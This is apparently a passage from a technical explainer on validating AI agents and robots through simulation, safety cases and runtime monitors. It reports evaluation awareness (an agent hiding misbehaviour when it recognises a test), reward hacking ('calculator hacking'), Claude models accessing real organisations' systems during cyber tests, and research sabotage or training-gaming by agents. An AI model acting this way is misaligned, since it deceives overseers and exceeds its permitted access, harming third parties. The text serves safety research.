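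The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of conversations with the 31 simulators. The most lenient simulator therefore predicted a failure rate of 22.2% when the real rate was 36.4%, a dangerous error of about 14 percentage points because it makes the agent look more reliable than it is. Most general-purpose models also overestimated success, though usually by less. Four models specially trained to imitate people underestimated it, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions.

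The simulated customers made the agent's job easier than people did. They were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

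These differences in style did not translate directly into differences in outcome. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group, GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 points on average, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. Making the simulator's style more human did not reliably bring success rates closer to those of people. In a test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more human-like in some respects, but its average difference from people in success rate rose from 18 to 29 points.

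Even the 63.6% figure may not hold for real customers, because the participants were playing a role and had no money at stake. The scoring program is also doubtful, because people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Neither judgment is enough for the warehouse operator, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid.

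The choice of simulator also mattered in other studies. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which more realistic simulated users substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the same agent completed 39.2% of tasks when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5% when GPT-5 did. The paper calls this variation minimal, but the 5.3-point difference would exceed a margin of five points. Its manual check found only 4 unsuitable replies among 312, so a simulator can affect the score even when almost all its replies are reasonable.

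User simulators are improving. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), 71.8% of conversations by UserLM-2.0, a specially trained model, passed a test of naturalness, compared with 10.2% for a prompted GPT-5.6-Sol and 100% for real conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 rated conversations from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a comparison of simulated and real users. Its trained simulators' ratings of assistants correlated better with the human ratings than prompted models' ratings did.

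Neither naturalness nor correlation bounds the reward gap, so the engineers still need some conversations with real customers. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests separately whether simulated users reproduce the overall success rate and whether the same conversations fail for the same reasons. The second test matters for paired trials. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people.

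### When the agent recognises the test

A robot's policy can react to the look of simulated images, as in PolaRiS. A language model may also infer from differences between the simulation and deployment that it is being tested, and behave accordingly. Its policy is the same function from inputs to actions in both settings, but the different inputs lead to different behaviour.

Suppose the customer-service agent issues a forbidden refund in 5% of ordinary conversations, but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the engineers will measure a rate of 1%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 5%. The measured rate can also be too high, because an agent may take more risks if it believes its actions have no real consequences.

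*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about where they came from, chosen to bring out that model's best performance. Performance was scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer scored higher than its predecessors.

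As with the classifier described earlier, these scores imply a minimum total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts, equal to 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)). Ignoring sampling error, the distance is at least 0.31 for the lowest score and 0.53 for the highest. Some of that distance comes from the choice of tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment, and notes that task cues may be unavoidable. If nobody yet uses a model for some high-stakes job, a request to do that job is suspicious no matter how realistic the simulated office is.

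A model that can recognise tests when asked may not think about them unprompted or act on the thought, so developers also count how often a model mentions being in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the rate in safety tests is consistent with the rate in deployment, except on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model.

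### Tests built from real conversations

Building tests from deployment data can make them harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
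3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and treat the observed rates as forecasts.
5. After release, repeat the same checks on real traffic and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in these replays as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the replays could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%.

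Forecasts of the rates themselves were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 who relied on this forecast would have released the model and exceeded the limit.

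The researchers separated two sources of error. They measured the effect of old conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in conversations begun by GPT-5.2 with its replies in conversations begun by GPT-5.4. They measured the effect of the test environment by comparing replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations with its behavior in real use. The largest errors came mainly from the environment, especially tools whose output depends on outside data. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

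The warehouse engineers would face the same problem. To replay last month's complaint about a missing parcel, they need the order database as it was when the customer complained. If the parcel has since arrived, the agent will see a different record and may make a different decision. Williams and colleagues found simulating the tools promising, even for complex agents inside OpenAI.

Replays also contain traces of the old model. In *EvalDetectBench*, transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Replacing up to the last nine messages with the judge's own did not remove this effect. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's test transcripts with deployment transcripts from its own family.

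The forecasts have two further limits as safety evidence. The same model checks the replies before and after release, so any misbehaviour it cannot recognise would be missing from both rates. The data also exclude business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the accuracy figures may not apply to agents that work mostly through tools.

### When the test environment is real

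The opposite mistake is to treat a real environment as a test. If engineers accidentally connect a test agent's refund tool to the live payment system, each refund costs real money. More realistic tests make this mistake harder to notice because the simulated company looks more like a real one.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a failure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. They generally treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real,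 Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It says that checking every route to the internet before testing and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. This is Anthropic's own account, published while it was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

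## From a numerical bound to a safety argument

A bound on the cost gap describes one policy under certain assumptions. The warehouse operator must make the broader decision of whether the robot may work among people. A *safety case* connects the bound to that decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a test result or other record that establishes a fact, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also lists *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would make the evidence insufficient. A safety case should explain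 how its developers have dealt with each defeater.

### A safety case for the warehouse robot

The main claim has to name the system, the place and the period. For the robot, the claim could be that this version of the policy will have an expected cost return of at most 5 on deliveries in this warehouse over the next six months.

The engineers tested the robot on dry floors, in normal lighting and with loads of up to 40 kg. They have no evidence about other conditions, so for those they assume the worst possible cost return, 100. For the margin argument to hold, three amounts must then fit within the limit.

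| Claim | Evidence | Share of the limit | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated cost is at most 4.1 | 3 million simulated runs with an average of 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| The cost gap in the tested conditions is at most 0.7 | About 580 paired trials | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| At most 0.2% of deliveries fall outside the tested conditions | None among 2,400 past deliveries | 0.2 | 1% |
| **Total** | | **5.0** | **5%** |

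The 0.1 added to the simulated average covers sampling error, by Hoeffding's inequality, and the contribution of steps after the first 1,000, which the simulation omits. Three million 1,000-step runs would take about 15 hours at the simulation speed that As and colleagues reported for SPiDR.

For the third claim, the engineers drew 2,400 deliveries at random from the past year's records and checked the conditions of each. None fell outside the tested conditions, which shows with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of the year's deliveries did. Even if the robot were in permanent contact on every delivery outside those conditions, these deliveries would add at most 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 to the average cost.

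This leaves 0.7 for the cost gap. If the paired differences again average zero with a standard deviation of 5, the betting method needs about 580 trials, up from about 350 when the whole margin and the full 5% error probability were allotted to the gap.

### How error probabilities combine

The argument can fail if any of the three claims is wrong. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 0.5% + 3.5% + 1% = 5%, even if the errors are related. The procedure could therefore clear a robot that exceeds its limit at most 5% of the time. This is different from the probability that this particular robot is unsafe, which also depends on how likely it was to be unsafe before the tests.

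A safety case with many claims needs a much stricter test for each one. Twenty claims at 95% confidence each give no guarantee that all twenty hold, just as twenty rounds of policy tests at 5% each give no overall guarantee. Even if the errors were independent, all twenty claims would hold only 36% of the time.

When several protections must all fail before harm occurs, their failure probabilities can be multiplied if the failures are independent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that detects objects with different kinds of sensor. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. But clear plastic film may fool both sensors at once. If every failure had a shared cause like this, both would miss one obstacle in 100, so an engineer who multiplies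 the probabilities also needs evidence that the failures are independent.

### Assumptions without an error probability

The 5% covers only sampling error. The case also depends on assumptions that need their own evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The bumper sensor records every contact | Staged contacts with each type of load | A box that sticks out above the bumper |
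| The trial deliveries resemble future ones | Random selection from the order system | A new customer with larger boxes |
| The operator installs the policy that the engineers tested | A digital fingerprint of the software | An automatic update from the supplier |
| People behave as they did in the trials | Video from the first weeks of normal use | Workers who come to trust the robot and step closer |

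If the engineers think there is a 10% chance that one of these assumptions is false, they should allow for a total error of 15%. The last assumption is especially hard to test in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. An estimate based on a million safe miles driven before that change would then overstate the cars' safety.

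Software updates are a particular problem for language-model agents. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company can change without notice. The warehouse's customer-service agent could therefore start using a different policy without the operator doing anything, and the old test results would no longer apply.

Outside reviewers can find assumptions that the developers missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own, because doing so would require situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human.

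The reviewers found counterexamples to the stealth requirement. In 2012, for example, a faulty software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes, although no one had hidden anything. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They recommend that developers give reviewers a model of the deployment environment and justify how long the case remains valid. For the warehouse, the equivalents are the list of tested conditions and the six-month limit.

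### What engineering standards require of a simulator

Other industries have procedures for deciding when to trust a simulation. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, dates from 2008 and reached its third version in 2024. Under it, analysts rate a model on factors such as its validation, the source of its input data, its treatment of uncertainty and its history of use. Decision-makers see these ratings along with the simulated results.

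ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, begins with the question the model should help answer. Engineers then define the model's *context of use* and assess the risk of relying on it. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on simulations in device applications. That guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones, so it would not cover a world model learned from video.

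For automated vehicles, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers use virtual tests as part of the evidence for approval if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The United Nations' guidelines for assessing automated driving, known as NATM, cover a simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. They combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use. The guidelines are not themselves binding.

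V&V 40's reasoning implies that the warehouse simulator would need the strongest evidence if the operator relied on it alone, because an error could injure someone. Paired trials reduce the simulator's influence on the decision. A good credibility rating can help reviewers judge whether the engineers chose suitable tests, but it doesn't bound the cost gap, so the engineers still have to show that the gap is at most 0.7.

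### Regulating the learned environment

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that regulators should examine learned environments directly. It observes that AI rules have mostly covered what systems generate and which actions they may take. World models also raise the question of whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use, since its errors can carry over to every system developers train or certify in it.

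If a world model understates how easily cars skid in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still score well when developers test it in the same model. A separate test set drawn from the model would not help, because it would contain the same error.

A buyer may also have to depend on the seller's simulator, since only the seller has the details of the sensors and their known failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that a public agency may then be unable to tell a robust system from one that works only in conditions the seller selected. They therefore want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. The warehouse operator could apply this by choosing the trial deliveries itself, without telling the robot's supplier in advance.

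Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical use. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared methods, and existing safety rules to keep requiring field tests in the meantime. They also want policymakers to set how much real-world validation each system needs. The brief reports no new experiments. It discloses that one of its authors, Fei-Fei Li, is chief executive of the world-model company World Labs.

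Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* applies the brief's proposal to a set of design and auditing principles. Under these principles, any kind of model must be validated if its predictions move equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification. The principles also call for a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did, along with the simulator version. After a collision in the warehouse, this record would help investigators find out whether the sensors, the simulator or the policy was at fault.

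### The world model in Guaranteed Safe AI

*Guaranteed Safe AI* is a family of proposals that would replace much of this statistical evidence with proof. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A world model, which in their usage need not be learned from data, describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

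They rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, like the video models described earlier. Level 3 requires human experts to fully audit models of cause and effect, and level 4 requires proof that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed.

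The model can represent some things, such as human behaviour, as a set of possibilities rather than an exact prediction, as long as the verifier checks every possibility. Suppose people in the warehouse can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, and the robot drives at 1 metre a second and can stop in 0.3 seconds. While it brakes, the robot covers 15 cm and a person up to 60 cm. Another 6 cm allows for one decision step before braking begins. If the robot always brakes when a person comes within 81 cm, it will stop before they can touch, whichever way the person walks. The proof fails if the person runs or steps out from behind a shelf that blocked the robot's view.

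This is an example of the main objection to such guarantees, that a proof about the model establishes nothing about situations where reality differs from it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong form of the objection, that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough.

They reply that the model should include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. For example, if a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least

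(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The reasoning is the same as in the coupling argument for the tight simulation lemma. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.0001 gives a guarantee of 90.5%, while an ε of 0.01 gives only 0.004%. To guarantee 99%, ε must be about 0.00001. The proof establishes how the policy behaves inside the model, but someone still has to establish ε with real data, and one-step error is still difficult to measure.

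Another reply is that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case accurate enough world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could obtain one they can inspect, or obtain one before the dangerous system does. The AI system's own model might be as hard to understand as the rest of the system.

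Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Testing depends on assumptions too. Paired trials, for example, assume that future deliveries resemble the trial ones. But different methods can depend on different assumptions. The trials measure the combined effect of all the errors that occur, including those nobody thought to model, whereas a proof covers only the effects that its authors included. The warehouse engineers could use a proof for the braking rule and trials for the rest.

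### Keeping an error rate from drifting

A learned system may also change its behaviour when it faces new situations in deployment. Buhl and colleagues address this in a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

The developers train the agent by *debate*. AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and receive rewards based on the decision of a judge, a model that imitates human judgment. The safety case has four main claims.

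1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays it well gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate will not drift past a slightly higher level, ε. This is claim C2.3.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

C2.3 extends the result from training to deployment, as the gap bound does for the warehouse robot. It relies on continued training, in which debate checks every answer and action during deployment and the developers regularly retrain the agent with the same reward. If new kinds of question cause more errors, retraining should reduce them again. The evidence for C2.3 must therefore show that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the agent.

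The agent can still do harm between updates. If no single decision can lose more than ρ, and the agent makes k decisions before the next update, the loss in that period is at most ρ × k. For the warehouse's customer-service agent, suppose each improper refund costs at most 50 euros. If the agent is updated after every 1,000 decisions, it could lose up to 50,000 euros before any correction. Updating it after every 100 decisions would reduce this to 5,000 euros.

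Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that C2.3 fails in *high-stakes* settings, where even a few errors can cause great harm, because retraining comes too late. C2.3 also relies on the other claims. Retraining cannot correct errors that the judge fails to recognise. An agent might also avoid certain high-scoring strategies so that training will not reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out. They do not think current methods can support a strong safety case of this kind.

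The fourth claim also requires care with probabilities. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, its error rate is 0.1%, and effective sabotage takes five bad actions. The expected number of errors is 1, and if the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. But an agent that wants to sabotage the research might concentrate its errors in one session. Without independence, an average of 1 shows only that the chance is at most 20%.

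### Monitoring the robot in use

The warehouse may change after the tests, for example when a leak makes the floor wet. The engineers can watch for such changes by running the simulator alongside the robot.

1. Before each move, the simulator predicts the next state and draws a region around it. The engineers calibrate the regions so that at most 1% of real outcomes fall outside them in normal conditions.
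2. After the move, the monitor checks whether the robot is inside the region.
3. The monitor updates a score that starts at 1. Each outcome outside the region multiplies the score by 20, and each outcome inside multiplies it by 0.81. Whenever the score falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1.
4. If the score reaches 1.44 million, a fallback controller takes over and stops the robot.

The multipliers suit a change that puts 20% of outcomes outside the region, compared with 1% in normal conditions. After such a change, an outcome outside the region is 20%/1% = 20 times as likely as in normal conditions, and an outcome inside is 80%/99% = 0.81 times as likely. The monitor uses a standard sequential test called CUSUM. Without the reset, the score would shrink to about 10⁻⁷⁹ in 20 seconds of normal driving, and the monitor would take far too long to detect a later change.

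A monitor that keeps resetting will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas the anytime-valid tests described earlier limit the probability of ever raising one. The monitor's threshold controls how often false alarms happen. On average, at least 1.44 million moves, or eight hours of driving, pass before one occurs. This assumes that the chance of an outcome outside the region never exceeds 1%, whatever happened on earlier moves. Real errors tend to cluster, for example on a rough patch of floor, so the engineers should check the false-alarm rate on recordings of whole shifts.

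### The harm done before the alarm

If the wet floor puts 20% of outcomes outside their regions, the monitor takes about 35 moves, or 0.7 seconds, to raise the alarm. If braking takes another 0.3 seconds, the robot covers about 85 cm in total before it stops, so the monitor cannot protect anyone closer than that in the robot's path.

In the worst case, the robot is in contact with something for all 50 moves. If the change comes at the start of a delivery, the cost return is

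1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹ = 39.5,

compared with 100 if the robot never stops. For that one delivery, the monitor prevents only about 60% of the possible cost. Its main benefit is that it protects later deliveries.

Suppose the floor becomes wet once in 100 shifts, at a random time, and stays wet until the end of the shift. At 20 seconds per delivery, 100 shifts contain 144,000 deliveries, an average of 720 of them on a wet floor. Without a monitor, these 720 could add 720 × 100/144,000 = 0.5 to the average cost, more than the 0.2 that the safety case allows for untested conditions. With the monitor, the change affects one delivery and adds about 0.0003.

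Small changes take longer to detect. If only 2% of outcomes fall outside their regions, the score still tends to fall, and the monitor hardly reacts. A monitor with multipliers of 2 and 0.99 would detect this change after about 3,600 moves, or 72 seconds. The robot could start or complete up to five deliveries in that time. The engineers could run both monitors and accept more false alarms.

The fallback also needs its own evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller would be dangerous, so the car needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe state. In the warehouse, the wet floor that triggers the alarm also makes the robot slower to stop. The braking tests must therefore include wet floors, even though the safety case for normal deliveries excludes them.

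### A quadcopter and a broomstick

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested this kind of comparison with DreamerV3, a method that trains a policy and a world model together. At every step, the world model predicts the next 16 observations. Once the real observations are available, the monitor computes their average absolute difference from the predictions. Because the policy and the world model learned from the same data, they assume that a large difference also means that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation.

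Researchers trained a 600-gram quadcopter to fly around the corners of a square, then disturbed it once in simulation and once in reality. In the real flight, someone hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error rose sharply in both flights and fell back to its earlier level after the quadcopter regained its balance.

Each set of predictions can be fully scored only 16 steps later, which would take 0.32 seconds at the warehouse robot's fifty decisions a second. A disturbance shows up sooner in the scores of predictions made just before it, but those scores also average in the normal steps before the disturbance.

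The error was also larger and more variable in ordinary real flight than in simulation. The real quadcopter seemed to climb more slowly than the simulated one, which caused a lasting mismatch in vertical speed. A threshold chosen in simulation could therefore cause constant false alarms, so engineers need to set it using normal flights of the real quadcopter.

When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the elbow gear ratio of a simulated robot arm to imitate a defect, the smoothed prediction error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the error had already reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up a ball. With a single fixed threshold, the monitor would either miss the defect or stop the arm during a normal pickup. Separate thresholds for different phases of the task could solve this. The experiments show that prediction errors can reveal sudden changes, but one real flight is too little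 evidence to estimate a detection rate.

### Runtime checks that preserve a proof

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use monitoring to apply a mathematical safety proof to a learning system. Engineers first prove that a set of permitted actions is safe in a model of the physics. Software then derives two runtime checks from that model. The *controller monitor* checks whether an action is permitted, and the *model monitor* checks whether the resulting movement agrees with the model's equations.

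Their simplest example is a car that can either accelerate at a fixed rate or coast. Suppose it is moving at 2 metres a second and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for 0.1 seconds. Under the model, its new speed must be 2.1 metres a second and it must have moved 20.5 cm. If the observed values differ, the model monitor reports a violation. Real sensors are never that exact, so a practical model has to allow a range of values, and the proof must cover the whole range.

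The learning program may choose freely among the permitted actions, for example to save time or energy. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe as long as every observed movement agrees with the model. They don't need to assume anything about how often the model is right, because the monitor checks each movement. But it checks a movement only after it happens, so it cannot guarantee that the next one will agree with the model.

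After a violation, the method lets the program try any action, including ones that the model classes as unsafe, instead of switching to a fallback. It does this because the model is now known to be wrong. The program then tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes correctly. In preliminary experiments with a simple model of adaptive cruise control, rewarding the program for staying close to the model's predictions reduced the number of unsafe states. The safety proof does not cover this recovery period, so a fallback that engineers have tested separately would be a better choice for a robot near people.

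### Changes that a monitor cannot see

A monitor that compares predictions with observations can miss a change in the robot's tasks. Suppose the robot's expected cost return is 3 on deliveries through wide aisles and 13 on deliveries through narrow ones. If 10% of deliveries use narrow aisles, the average is 4. If a new customer's orders raise that share to 30%, the average becomes 6 and exceeds the limit, even though every prediction is as accurate as before. The operator can detect this change by tracking the mix of deliveries.

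A monitor also depends on the robot's sensors. Fulton and Platzer assume that the system observes the full state, which is rarely true in a warehouse. If neither the camera nor the simulator captures clear film, the predicted and observed images can agree while the robot scrapes along a wrapped pallet. The monitor also can't detect a change in what counts as harm, because the robot moves exactly as it did before. For example, a light touch may do serious damage if the shelves now hold glass.

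Gradual changes can go unnoticed if the world model keeps learning. As the brakes wear out, the model learns to predict longer stopping distances, so its prediction errors stay small while the danger grows. The engineers can detect such changes by also comparing the robot's movements with the predictions of a frozen copy of the model from the time of the safety tests.

The monitor cannot detect some dangers until the harm occurs. If a shelf has come loose but the robot has not yet touched it, all the robot's movements so far will agree with the simulator, so the monitor can raise an alarm only after the shelf has started to fall.
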